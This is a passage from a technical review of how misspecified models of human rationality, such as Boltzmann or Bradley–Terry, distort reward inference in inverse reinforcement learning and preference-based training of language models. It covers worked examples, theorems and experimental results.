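The STARC distance also limits how much a person can lose when a machine switches to a policy that scores at least as high under the inferred reward. The loss under the true reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance, and in the worst case at least another constant times the distance. Any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

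Skalse and Abate use this distance to define robustness. Let f be the assumed rationality model and g the way the person really chooses, each a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The model f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), where R₁ is the reward the observer infers and R₂ is what the person values. The definition also requires that f recover the reward to within ε when f is correct, that f be able to produce every policy g can produce, and that f and g differ.

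The Boltzmann-rational model provably tolerates an error exactly when the person behaves like a Boltzmann-rational person whose reward function is within distance ε of their own. Many mild biases might pass this test. The impatient person fails it completely, because they behave like someone who prefers A, and with two options that preference is at distance 1 from their own.

### What a wrong β changes

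Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already identified which errors leave the ordering of policies exactly right. For the Boltzmann-rational model, only errors in β do. An observer who assumes half the true β infers rewards twice their true size, which changes no preference, so the STARC distance is zero. By Hong and colleagues' measure, the inferred reward is still wrong. If A is worth one unit more than B, the observer infers a difference of two units, an error of one unit.

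The rationality model can be wrong in many more ways if the inferred reward only has to identify the best policies. It is enough that the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best action most often, whatever pattern their mistakes follow. In the example of the person with three options, the observer still ranks A first and fails only to recover the order of B and C. Schwarzer and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that a wrong behaviour model almost always produces incorrect reward functions. That is fair if the whole ordering has to be right, but it omits this more encouraging result. The result covers carelessness but not impatience or false beliefs, because "best" here means best under the assumed discount factor and transition probabilities.

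If a model assumes that a person is perfectly rational, a single mistake contradicts it. Under this assumption, the person's choices reveal only which option is best, not how the others rank. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) considers a learner who assumes an expert always acts optimally, when the expert takes the best action only with probability 1 − ε. The paper treats this as Bayesian inference with the wrong likelihood, and the long-run effect depends on the problem.

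Changing β moved the probability that the person values A more from 0.88 to 0.9997 because ten choices leave the observer uncertain, and β determines how quickly the observer becomes confident. β is harmless in Skalse and Abate's theorems because in them the observer knows the person's whole policy, as if after unlimited data, which leaves no uncertainty for β to affect.

*A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a theorem about an observer who has a list of candidate attitudes to risk and updates the probability of each at a chosen "learning rate", which plays much the same part as β. Unless the person being observed chooses completely at random, the probabilities converge on the right candidate at any positive rate. Before they converge, the observer becomes overconfident if the rate is too high and learns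 slowly if it is too low.

If the observer already knows some of the rewards, a wrong β can still produce a wrong ranking, even with unlimited data. Suppose A is known to be worth one unit, and the person takes A over B 70% of the time in the long run. The observer concludes that B is worth 0.15 units if β = 1, and 0.58 if β = 2. Both values put A ahead of B. But if a machine can also offer an option C, known from another source to be worth 0.5 units, it will rank C above B if it assumes β = 1 and B above C if it assumes β = 2. Skalse and Abate's theorem does not cover this case, because the known rewards fix the scale, so changing β no longer rescales all the rewards by the same factor.

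### Errors in the discount factor and in beliefs

In 2023, Skalse and Abate also proved that any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities removes the guarantee that the inferred reward has the right best policies. In 2024, they used the STARC distance to show that nearly correct numbers do not give nearly correct preferences in the worst case, contrary to what they had supposed in 2023. If the assumed discount factor differs at all from the true one, the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true reward by this measure. This applies to perfect rationality, Boltzmann rationality and every other model in which the cancelling bonuses and charges have no effect on behaviour, in any environment where actions sometimes affect what happens next.

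A version of the paper's three-state example shows how this happens. A person can go straight to a goal, which is worth one unit, or take a training course first. Carla and David both plan with a discount factor of 0.89, but the observer assumes 0.90.

| Person | Reward for starting the course | Reward one step later | Value of the course at 0.89 | Value of the course at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
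| Carla | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| David | −178 | 200 | 0 | 2 |

Carla finds the course neither pleasant nor useful, while David finds it very hard but very rewarding afterwards. At a discount factor of 0.89, both prefer going straight by one unit, so with β = 1 both go straight 73% of the time. The observer cannot tell them apart and concludes that going straight is better by one unit for both. At a discount factor of 0.90, this is true for Carla, but for David the course is better by one unit. Since there is only one decision to make, the STARC distance between the inferred reward and David's true reward is 1.

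The difficulty remains even if David's own discount factor is the proper standard and he is right to skip the course. An observer who assumes 0.90 could just as well infer a reward of 180 for starting the course and −200 one step later, since these also cancel at 0.90. At 0.89, those rewards make the course better by one unit, the opposite of what David and Carla want.

The example works only with large rewards. When the discount factors differ by 0.01, the later reward has to exceed 100 units to reverse a preference of one unit. A difference of 0.1 requires more than 10 units, and 0.001 requires more than 1,000. The theorem holds for arbitrarily small errors because it doesn't limit the size of the rewards relative to the preference they produce.

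False beliefs work the same way, except that the observer's error changes the weights on winning and losing rather than on now and later. If a person thinks a gamble succeeds 70% of the time and the observer assumes they think 71%, the observer misjudges the gamble's value to them by 0.01 times the difference in value between winning and losing. If that difference is more than 100 units, the error can reverse a one-unit preference.

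Skalse and Abate also describe a slippery grid on which two reward functions are identical for someone who knows about the slipping and opposite for someone who does not. Suppose a step to the right is equally likely to go straight, diagonally up or diagonally down. A reward of 1 for any step right then has the same average as a reward of 2 for each diagonal slip and −1 for going straight, so a person who knows the grid is slippery would step right equally often under either reward. A person who thinks steps always go straight would expect 1 for stepping right under the first reward and −1 under the second.

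Their most general negative result covers every rationality model in which a small change in rewards produces a small change in behaviour, including the Boltzmann-rational model. Under every such model, two policies can be close even when the STARC distance between their reward functions is at least 1. For example, a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 who values A 0.04 units more than B chooses A 51% of the time, while one who values B 0.04 units more than A chooses A 49% of the time. An error of two percentage points in the observed rate would therefore reverse the inferred preference.

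Skalse and Abate do not find this case very worrying, since an observer could exclude reward functions that are close to zero. However, they proved that fixing the overall size of the reward function does not help. A person who values A at 100.02 and B at 99.98 has large rewards but still hardly cares which they get. It would help to know that the two values differ by at least one unit. People who prefer A would then choose it at least 73% of the time, while people who prefer B would choose A at most 27% of the time, so a small error could not lead an observer to mistake one group for the other.

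### Why the theorems disagree

In all of Skalse and Abate's worst cases, the preference is small compared with the rewards that make it up. David's penalty and benefit are each close to 200 units and almost cancel. The STARC distance ignores scale, so dividing all his rewards by 100 leaves the distance at 1. His rewards are then at most 2, but he prefers going straight by only 0.01 units and behaves almost at random.

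Hong and colleagues measure errors in units of reward, and their bounds grow with R_max. With rewards of at most 2, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor can change the value of the course by at most 0.02 units. They would call that a small error, yet it is enough to reverse David's preference. David loses little if the course is one minor decision among many, but he loses everything the machine could have gained for him if the course is the only thing it decides.

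Worst cases can also be rare. Suppose the three rewards in the example, for going straight, starting the course and finishing it, are independent draws from the same normal distribution with mean zero. Using a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.90 then reverses the preference for about one person in 600. Using 0.80 reverses it for 1.7% of people, and 0.50 for about 7%. Reversals are much more common if costs and benefits tend to cancel. If the later reward is typically a hundred times the size of the net preference, an error of 0.01 reverses the preference for one person in four. Studying, saving and exercising may well have this structure, with a large cost now and a larger benefit later. People might especially want help with such decisions, and the pessimistic theorem is the better guide to these cases.

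Skalse and Abate raise two further objections to the optimistic theorem. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and they leave open whether log-concavity normally holds. The two problems are connected, because if the reward can change in some direction without changing behaviour, the log-likelihood is flat in that direction, so c is zero and the bound is infinite. The theorem can therefore apply only when the designer has described the reward with a few parameters that each affect behaviour. Hong and colleagues' grid experiments had one unknown, the reward at the goal. They treat ambiguity as separate from misspecification and say that future work should consider the two together.

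According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the ambiguity from a flat direction causes no problems under the standard models as long as the machine uses the reward in the environment where it learned it. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) leave flat directions out of the estimate, then ask for further demonstrations in the environments that would reveal most about the reward. They measure error by how much worse a policy based on the inferred reward performs in each of a fixed set of environments.

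If the demonstrator follows the assumed model and the rewards are bounded, this loss shrinks roughly as 1/n after n rounds of demonstrations. If the demonstrator departs from the model, for example because the assumed temperature is wrong, the guarantees hold with an additional error proportional to the demonstrator's suboptimality. This result resembles Hong and colleagues' optimistic theorem but does not require log-concavity in the flat directions. The guarantees do not protect against a severe bias, because the additional error is then large too.

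Regularisation can also deal with flat directions, by adding curvature that pulls the estimate towards a default. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) uses it for a learner with inexact knowledge of the environment. One part of the paper's bound is proportional to the error in the learner's beliefs divided by √ζ, where ζ is the strength of the regularisation. Another part grows with √ζ. At the recommended ζ, both parts shrink only with the square root of the belief error, so the error has to become a hundred times smaller to make them ten times smaller.

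Skalse and Abate acknowledge a limit of worst-case analysis, which is that one contrived pair of reward functions is enough to make a model count as not robust. They suggest considering only likely reward functions, such as simple ones. If a model is ε-robust on a set that contains the true reward with 95% probability, and the algorithm also chooses from that set, the inferred reward is within ε of the truth with at least 95% probability. Some restrictions remove the problem. For example, if only one transition in the environment carries a reward, a wrong discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. But it is hard to find a set that leaves out the reward functions of invented people like David and still includes those of all real people.

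### Where the posterior settles

General results in statistics, unlike either group of theorems, describe how a reward posterior changes as evidence builds up under a wrong model. *Stochastic Optimal Control with Side Information and Bayesian Learning* (2026) gives conditions under which the posterior converges on the parameter value with the highest expected log-likelihood, which is also the value with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the process that generates the data. The posterior then concentrates on the true process if it is among the candidates and on the closest candidate otherwise, and becomes just as narrow in either case. Kleijn and van der Vaart developed much of the theory for when the true process is not among the candidates, and showed that the width of the posterior may then be a poor guide even to sampling uncertainty.

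The impatient person in the earlier example values B one unit more than A but chooses A 700 times in a thousand. With β = 1 and a flat prior on the difference in value, the posterior is centred on a preference for A of 0.85 units. Its standard deviation is 0.07, so the true value is 27 standard deviations from the centre.

The least wrong candidate is the one that predicts behaviour best, and it can predict behaviour perfectly while getting the preference wrong. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the distance between real and fitted behaviour by several terms that shrink as data accumulate, plus a misspecification term that does not. For the impatient person, the misspecification term is zero even though the inferred preference is wrong, because the fitted model also predicts that they take A 70% of the time.

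A small error in the model can also cause a large change in the observer's long-run beliefs. Suppose the observer considers only two possibilities, that the person values A one unit more than B or B one unit more than A, when in fact the person is almost indifferent. If the person chooses A 50.5% of the time, 10,000 choices give log odds of about 100 in favour of A. If they choose A 49.5% of the time, the log odds are about 100 in favour of B. A bias that shifts the choice rate by one percentage point can therefore make the observer nearly certain of the opposite conclusion.

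Economists have found similar jumps in other models of learning. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020) showed that when people learn from one another's actions, arbitrarily small misperceptions of what others are like can make everyone certain of something false. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) finds discontinuous changes even for a single learner whose data always depend on the truth.

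In the near-indifference example, the observer can avoid the jump by letting the difference in value take any size. The estimate then moves smoothly from 0.02 units in favour of A to 0.02 units in favour of B. This doesn't help in the impatience example, where the posterior already allowed every possible difference and still ended up 27 standard deviations from the truth.

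## What happens when biased demonstrators are treated as noisily rational?

Researchers have used experiments to study how often a wrong rationality model does harm, which worst-case theorems do not show. They have mostly used simulated demonstrators because, as Chan and colleagues explain, a researcher has to know the true reward to check an inferred one. Asking people what they value would not settle what the true reward is, because biases may distort their answers too. With a simulated demonstrator, the researcher chooses both the reward and the bias.

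Two of these studies seem to disagree. Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased person as noisily rational can be worse than learning nothing from them. Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the rationality model led to small errors in the inferred reward.

### Worse than learning nothing

Chan and colleagues generated 20 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. Three states carried a reward, each with four possible values, giving 64 candidate reward functions. A simulated demonstrator acted for 3, 15 or 30 steps. The observer, which was given everything except the reward, then applied Bayes' rule exactly to all 64 candidates.

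The score was the log loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the observer gives to the true reward function. An observer who is certain of the truth scores 0. One who learns nothing and gives all 64 candidates the same probability scores ln 64, or about 4.16. A confidently wrong observer's score has no upper limit.

Each demonstrator had one bias, such as short-sightedness, optimism or loss aversion. When the observer ignored the bias and assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10, the log loss rose sharply. The rise was far larger than the differences in loss between correctly modelled biases, and the loss could end up higher than if the observer had kept its prior.

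The ten choices between A and B show how this can happen. Suppose the person values B one unit more but takes A seven times out of impatience. An observer who assumes β = 1 then gives the truth a probability of 0.018, for a log loss of 4.0, compared with 0.69 for keeping the even prior odds. If the person takes A in 700 of 1,000 rounds, the log loss rises to 400.

The size of the loss also depends on the assumed β. In this example, β = 10 gives a loss of 40 after ten choices, while β = 0 makes every choice uninformative and leaves the observer with the prior. A noisily rational model with a low enough β would therefore have done about as well as the prior in the random problems too, so part of the damage came from overconfidence. This fits Bajgar and colleagues' finding that slightly underestimating β seems safer than overestimating it.

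But a lower β would not have corrected the direction of the error. Chan and colleagues give the example of a small grid with a large reward at the top and a smaller one at the bottom. A person who plans at most four steps ahead overlooks the top reward and walks to the bottom. A Boltzmann-rational person would do that only if the bottom reward were nearly as good, so an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the two rewards are nearly equal.

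The observer could avoid most of this with an imperfect model of the bias. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength gave much better inferences than assuming Boltzmann rationality. Even an observer who got the type slightly wrong, mistaking a fixed planning horizon for a low discount factor or the reverse, did better than one who assumed only noise.

This is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's theorem that any error in the discount factor can make the inferred preferences badly wrong. Their worst cases require large rewards that nearly cancel out, which is rare when rewards are drawn from a short list of values. The results on random problems therefore suggest that an approximate model is often good enough, but they aren't evidence that it would be good enough for decisions such as studying or saving.

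### What a short-sighted driver reveals

An observer who knows the bias can sometimes learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. Chan and colleagues show this with a simulated driver who wants to move into the right-hand lane and keep a speed of 1.2. Two cars in that lane travel at 0.8. The observer knows everything about the driver's reward except the weight on speed, which may be 0.5, 1, 2 or 4.

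A driver who plans seven time steps ahead merges between the two cars whatever the weight on speed, so an observer learns almost nothing about that weight from the manoeuvre. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead merges if the weight is low, but leaves the road to overtake the car in front if it is high enough. An observer who knows how short-sighted this driver is can therefore infer the weight from the manoeuvre.

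| Steps planned ahead | Log loss over the four weights | Similarity of inferred and true weights | Return from the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

With four equally likely weights, an observer who learns nothing has a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386. The loss for the driver who plans seven steps ahead is close to this, so that driver's behaviour reveals practically nothing about the weight. The loss would be ln 2, or 0.693, if behaviour separated two of the weights from the other two, and would average 0.75 × ln 3, or 0.824, if it separated one from the other three. The losses for three and five steps are almost exactly these two values, so the short-sighted driver's behaviour seems to reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question about the value of speed.

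The last two columns come from a second method, which estimates a single set of weights for all the driving features. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the inferred and true weights, and equals 1 when the inferred weights are in the right proportions. A return of 1 is the best possible under the true reward, and 0 is the return from driving straight at constant speed. With seven steps, the inferred weights were badly wrong, yet a car optimized for them still achieved 86% of the possible gain. The method's search started at the true weights, an advantage that no real observer has.

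The same pattern appeared in the random problems when the observer used the correct model. Many strengths of bias made inference harder, especially extreme ones, but every type of bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the demonstrator revealed more than a rational one. With 30 steps of behaviour, the most informative demonstrator was a strong optimist. The next best had the opposite of an illusion of control and treated likely and unlikely outcomes almost alike. A golfer with this bias and a 70% chance of clearing the pond would plan as if the chance were 52%. Because Chan and colleagues compared each type of bias at its most informative strength, this result doesn't show that typical biases are informative.

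Noisy choices can also reveal how much a person values something. Suppose one option is worth θ > 0 and the other is worth nothing. A perfectly rational person always takes the first option, whatever θ is. A Boltzmann-rational person takes it more often the larger θ is, so an observer can infer θ from how often they make mistakes. Chan and colleagues prove that noisy behaviour can be fully informative in cases where rational behaviour reveals nothing. The proof assumes that the observer knows β and the person's exact choice probabilities. An observer who doesn't know β can infer only the product βθ.

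Experiments by Schwarzer and colleagues with a simulated robot arm support the same conclusion. Some of their demonstrators reached for a point at a fixed offset from the goal, or in the extreme case for the goal's mirror image. A network trained on tasks with known rewards learned to correct for this error and inferred nearly optimal behaviour. It did less well when the demonstrations were very noisy, because random errors destroy information that a consistent error leaves recoverable.

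This took the large amount of labelled data described earlier. When demonstrators circled around a wrong position, the network moved the arm 93% of the way to the goal after the full training, but only 50% after training on 80 tasks with 100 labels each. Chan and colleagues suggest that training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task could be another way to benefit, but they did not test whether people can do this reliably.

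### Adding a little bias at a time

Hong and colleagues started with demonstrators who fitted the assumed model perfectly and then increased the bias step by step. Their simplest tasks were three grid worlds with a goal worth 3, a closer waypoint worth 1, and lava worth nothing. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction, so the longer trip to the goal was also riskier. The observer knew all this except the reward at the goal, which it estimated by choosing the most likely of 64 values between 1 and 4.

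Some demonstrators underestimated the chance of slipping, which drew them towards the goal. Others had too small a discount factor and preferred the waypoint. The researchers calculated exactly how often each demonstrator would visit each square, so the observer effectively had unlimited data. In all three worlds, the squared error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator and the model, as they had expected from their optimistic theorem.

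The change in behaviour was a better guide to the reward error than the size of the false belief. In the world where the reward error rose fastest as the belief became more wrong, the demonstrator's behaviour also moved away from the model fastest. Researchers can therefore better judge whether a bias matters by asking how much it changes what people do in the task at hand. This has limits, because the impatient person's choices alone don't reveal their large departure from the true model.

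The second task was Lunar Lander, a computer game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 recorded observations. One group of simulated demonstrators had false beliefs about how strongly the engines accelerate the craft. Another group had not finished training, like people who are still learning the game. The Boltzmann-rational model fits learners badly because, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out, it requires them to know the exact value of every action. Even so, small departures from the model again went with small errors in the inferred reward.

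These tasks limited how wrong the observer could be. In the grid worlds, the observer never considered values for the goal below the waypoint's, so no bias could make it conclude that the demonstrator preferred the waypoint. And because only one reward was unknown, the observer could not infer two large rewards that cancelled each other out, as happened with David and the training course.

### One error, three verdicts

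A simplified version of the grid task shows why the two groups reached different conclusions. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between a waypoint three steps away, worth 1, and a goal ten steps away, worth 3. Apart from their discount factor, the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. The observer assumes a discount factor of 0.98 and treats 64 possible values for the goal, from 1 to 4, as equally likely. The table assumes 10,000 choices at exactly the expected rates.

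| Person's discount factor | Inferred reward of the goal | Squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 2.74 | 0.07 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 2.30 | 0.49 | 301 |
| 0.90 | 1.54 | 2.13 | 1,552 |

The squared error, which Hong and colleagues use to score an inference, is small in the first row and grows smoothly as the person becomes more impatient. By the log loss that Chan and colleagues use, even the first row is far worse than the 4.2 that an observer would have scored by ignoring all 10,000 choices. A machine that pursued the inferred reward would still act without mistakes in every row, because it would go to the goal each time, as a person with the assumed discount factor would.

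The log loss is high because the posterior becomes narrow around the wrong value. In the first row, the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.03 and misses the true value by 0.26. With only 100 choices, the posterior is wide enough to include the true value, and the log loss is 3.1, which is better than the prior's. With 1,000 choices, the log loss rises to 5.2, which is worse than the prior's. Squared error doesn't measure this false confidence because it uses only a point estimate.

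The two groups also studied errors of different sizes. Chan and colleagues replaced whole types of bias with noise, often for demonstrators who were far from rational, whereas Hong and colleagues increased the bias from zero. Where the designs overlap, the results agree. An observer that assumes the right type of bias but the wrong strength has a small model error by Hong and colleagues' definition, and such observers did fairly well in Chan and colleagues' experiments.

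Which score matters depends on how the machine uses what it infers. If it follows the single best estimate in a familiar task, the squared error or the reward it earns is the better guide. If it uses the posterior to decide when to be careful or ask a question, false confidence is dangerous, so the log loss is more relevant. The choice of score also helps explain why Shah and colleagues, in the experiments described earlier, found that a machine assuming Boltzmann rationality earned 80% of the possible reward. They measured reward, and a machine can earn a lot of it with badly calibrated beliefs.

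### Options the person never considered

So far the observer has known which options the person had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study observers who are wrong about those options. In their example, a shop sells peanuts in an expensive, flashy packet and in a cheaper, plain packet that contains more. A shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. An observer who thinks the shopper saw both packets infers that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

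Under the Boltzmann-rational model, this error builds up quickly. Suppose the observer starts with even odds on which packet the shopper values more, and assumes the difference is one unit. The shopper saw only one packet, so buying it is no evidence of which they prefer. But if the observer assumes that β = 1 and that the shopper saw both packets, each purchase multiplies the odds that the shopper prefers the flashy one by 2.7. After ten purchases, the odds are 22,000 to 1.

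Freedman and colleagues tested several errors of this kind in four 20-by-20 grid worlds. The simulated person demonstrated the best route among those available to them, and the machine inferred how much the person minded lava and how much they minded spending time. Reaching the goal was worth 2. For each kind of error, they drew 24 random pairs of true and assumed sets of routes. They measured regret, the true reward the machine lost by assuming the wrong set instead of the right one.

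| Observer's error | Was the best route open to the person? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of the person's routes | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds routes the person did not have | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds routes the person did not have | No | 0.228 |
| Does both | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the error usually didn't change what the machine did. Where the mean is negative, the wrong assumption helped slightly. This can happen when the person took the best route of all, because an observer who imagines extra alternatives then correctly concludes that the person prefers their route to those as well.

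The first two rows mirror each other exactly, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. Suppose the person would choose the same route from either set, and mistaking the first set for the second is as likely as the reverse. Swapping the two sets then turns every loss into an equal gain, so the average regret is zero. The theorem does not cover designers whose errors all go in one direction. Their errors may well do so, because it is easier to overlook the limits of another person's attention than to invent limits that person does not have.

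The last row contains the severe cases, with a maximum regret of 24.7. In one example, the person's two possible routes were both long and full of lava, and the person took the slightly better one. The observer's set contained this route and several shorter ones with less lava, but not the worse route that the person had rejected. The chosen route was therefore the worst in the observer's set, and the reward that best explained it was the reverse of the true one, so the observer inferred that the person liked lava and long journeys. A few cases like this account for most of the average regret. The standard deviation was 6.4, so with 24 cases the mean of 2.059 is quite uncertain.

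Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers lean towards assuming a large set of options, because the severe error occurs only if the person had options that the observer leaves out. This would help with the last row but make the fourth row more likely, where the observer includes options that the person overlooked. The shopper's case belongs in the fourth row, as does the one realistic bias the researchers tested, in which the person considered only routes that end at the goal. The best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so the person gave a poor demonstration, and the machine's regret was 0.666.

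### Mistakes that people repeat

The Boltzmann-rational model treats each mistake as independent, but people tend to repeat their mistakes. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a commuter with three routes to work, of which B is the shortest. The commuter takes route A four days in a row. Even if the observer already knows that the commuter wants the shortest route, the model still predicts route B for the fifth day, because it treats the four days as unrelated mistakes.

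Their alternative applies the exponential rule to whole policies:

P(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

Here J(π) is the expected total discounted reward of policy π. The person draws a policy once, with better policies more likely, and keeps to it. Each action is therefore evidence about the policy, so after the person has taken route A for four days, the model predicts route A again.

An observer who treats a habit as a series of independent decisions can become very confident about a person's values from what is really one observation. Suppose a commuter values either route A or route B one unit more, the observer starts with even odds between the two, and β = 1. If the commuter chooses afresh each day, four days on route A give odds of 55 to 1 that the commuter prefers it. If the commuter chose once, with the same β, and then stuck to that route, the odds are 2.7 to 1 however many days pass.

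Laidlaw and Dragan tested how well their model predicted each player's next action in recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Each game lasted about three minutes. The ordinary Boltzmann model predicted no better than random guessing in all three kitchen layouts. Their model, which used no recordings of people in advance, did nearly as well as a network trained to imitate other players.

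Most of the recorded actions, though, were "stay", meaning the player did nothing. The Boltzmann model seldom predicts this because it assumes that players keep working. Its predictions improved when the researchers left those actions out, but the new model and the imitation network still predicted better. The researchers also tested a version of the new model that had no information about the reward. It predicted almost as well as the full version when the "stay" actions were included, but poorly when they were removed.

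The choice of β may also have put the Boltzmann model at a disadvantage in the comparison. Laidlaw and Dragan set β to 10 because noisier simulated players scored almost nothing in the game, not because 10 fitted the recordings best. A lower β might have predicted people better, but no value of β would let the model learn a player's habits during a game.

They did not infer any rewards, but they argue that a model that cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known cannot recover the reward from behaviour. This is not always true, because Skalse and Abate showed that an observer can still identify the best policies if people take the best action more often than any other. Some of the Overcooked players did not meet this condition because they repeatedly took the same inferior action in the same situation. An observer who applied the Boltzmann model to players who mostly stand still would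 probably infer that they enjoy standing still.

### From simulated demonstrators to people

Hong and colleagues came closest to testing reward inference on real behaviour. Ten people played a version of Lunar Lander with simplified controls, and the researchers trained a network to imitate them. The players showed an unplanned bias of a kind that simulations may miss. They tended to misjudge gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre.

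The imitation then served as the demonstrator. The observer modeled the demonstrator as a mixture that followed the imitation with probability α and a nearly optimal player otherwise. As α rose, the model error and the error in the inferred position of the pad both fell. Small model errors never led to large reward errors.

The researchers also reversed the roles. They kept the nearly optimal player as the observer's model and made the demonstrator follow the human imitation a fraction ε of the time, which places the demonstrator in an ε-contamination class around that model. The model error again limited the reward error. This is encouraging, but it covers only one particular contamination and not the worst one in the class, which produced the wide ranges for the ten choices.

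The mixture also makes improving a model look easier than it is. The researchers already had the demonstrator's policy, so every increase in α moved the model directly towards it. By contrast, someone who adds short-sightedness to a model of people who actually have false beliefs may improve its predictions while moving the inferred reward further from the true one. Pooling ten players into one policy also hid any differences between them.

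In both Lunar Lander and Overcooked, the game supplied the reward, so the researchers had to assume that players wanted what the game rewards and not, for instance, to experiment or to finish quickly. Simulations avoid that assumption, but the programmer decides which biases occur and how strong they are. Chan and colleagues gave each demonstrator a single bias, while people have several at once, some of which nobody has described. Their experiments can show that a bias of a given strength does harm, but not how common that strength is among people.

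No published study appears to have repeated these experiments with many human demonstrators, although applications of inverse reinforcement learning have grown much larger. The largest that Rawat and Rust know of is a Google Maps project that used 110 million trips to estimate a reward function with 360 million parameters, and improved route quality by 16–24%. This result shows that the recommendations improved, but not whether drivers avoid a hilly road because they dislike hills or because they overestimate the delay.

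## Does the rationality model matter when people compare options?

Developers of language models learn people's preferences mostly from comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers, and picks the better one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that these labels are judgements, not ground truth, and that an annotator may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. To turn the labels into a reward, developers need a rationality model, and they nearly always use the Boltzmann-rational one with a single β. The assumption that β is the same for every comparison matters a great deal, though its value matters little.

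### The Bradley–Terry model

For two options, the Boltzmann-rational model reduces to a logistic function of β times the difference in reward. Developers call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry.

The developer trains a neural network, the reward model, to give every answer a score r. Training makes the sum of

−log logistic(β(r_chosen − r_rejected))

over all comparisons as small as possible, which is the same as making the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains the language model to give answers that score higher.

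*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the Bradley–Terry model assumes that preferences are never circular, that one number captures the quality of an answer, that only the difference between two answers' numbers matters, and that annotators have no individual effect on the comparisons. It also says that real data often violate these assumptions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the model as a local approximation and notes that the zero level of the reward is arbitrary for each prompt. Adding ten units to the reward of every answer to one prompt, for example, changes no predicted choice.

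### When the scale of the reward matters

Doubling β halves the fitted rewards and leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so developers usually set β to 1. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model from a more general model by assuming logistic noise and setting the noise scale to 1.

This convention has consequences if another part of the training depends on the size of the rewards. Developers commonly penalise a language model for moving away from its starting version, which limits how far it can exploit errors in the reward model. If the penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best policy is

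π(answer) ∝ π_start(answer) × exp(r(answer)/λ)

Suppose annotators prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time, and the starting model gives the two answers equally often. At β = 1 the fitted difference is 0.85 units, and with λ = 0.5 the trained model gives A 84% of the time. At β = 0.5 and the same λ, the fitted difference is 1.7 units, and the trained model gives A 97% of the time. The developer can cancel this change by doubling λ. In Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, only the product of β and λ affects the result. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) shows the derivation with β fixed at 1.

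Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) note in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that the scale can matter when the training objective has extra terms. For example, a penalty on large rewards distorts the estimates more at a low β, because explaining the same choices then requires larger rewards.

Assuming a single β causes a more serious problem if people take more care over some comparisons than others. Suppose an annotator compares A with B carefully (β = 1) and picks A 73% of the time, so A is worth one unit more than B. The same annotator compares C with B in a hurry (β = 0.5) and picks C 65% of the time, so C is worth 1.2 units more than B. A developer who assumes β = 1 for both comparisons infers that C is worth only 0.6 units more than B and wrongly ranks A above C, as would a developer who assumed any other single β.

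### A separate β for each comparison

Horter and colleagues let β depend on whether a label looks like the product of a cognitive bias. A language model acting as a judge estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a bias, and the label then gets

β = logistic(k(θ − D))

where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. On their larger dataset, k was 30 and θ was 0.4, so a label with D = 0.3 gets a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05.

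The researchers tested the method on questions designed to trigger known biases. In the best-known example, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who is concerned about discrimination. Most then judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. The researchers reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and the typical biased one, and generated labels that favoured the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train the language model Mistral-7B.

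Before this training, the language model chose the correct answer on 42.4% of the test questions in the larger dataset. Training with β fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1 reduced accuracy to about 1.7%. Training on the same labels with a separate β for each comparison raised it to 67.6%.

| Correct to biased labels | Accuracy with β = 1 | Accuracy with β set per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
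| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

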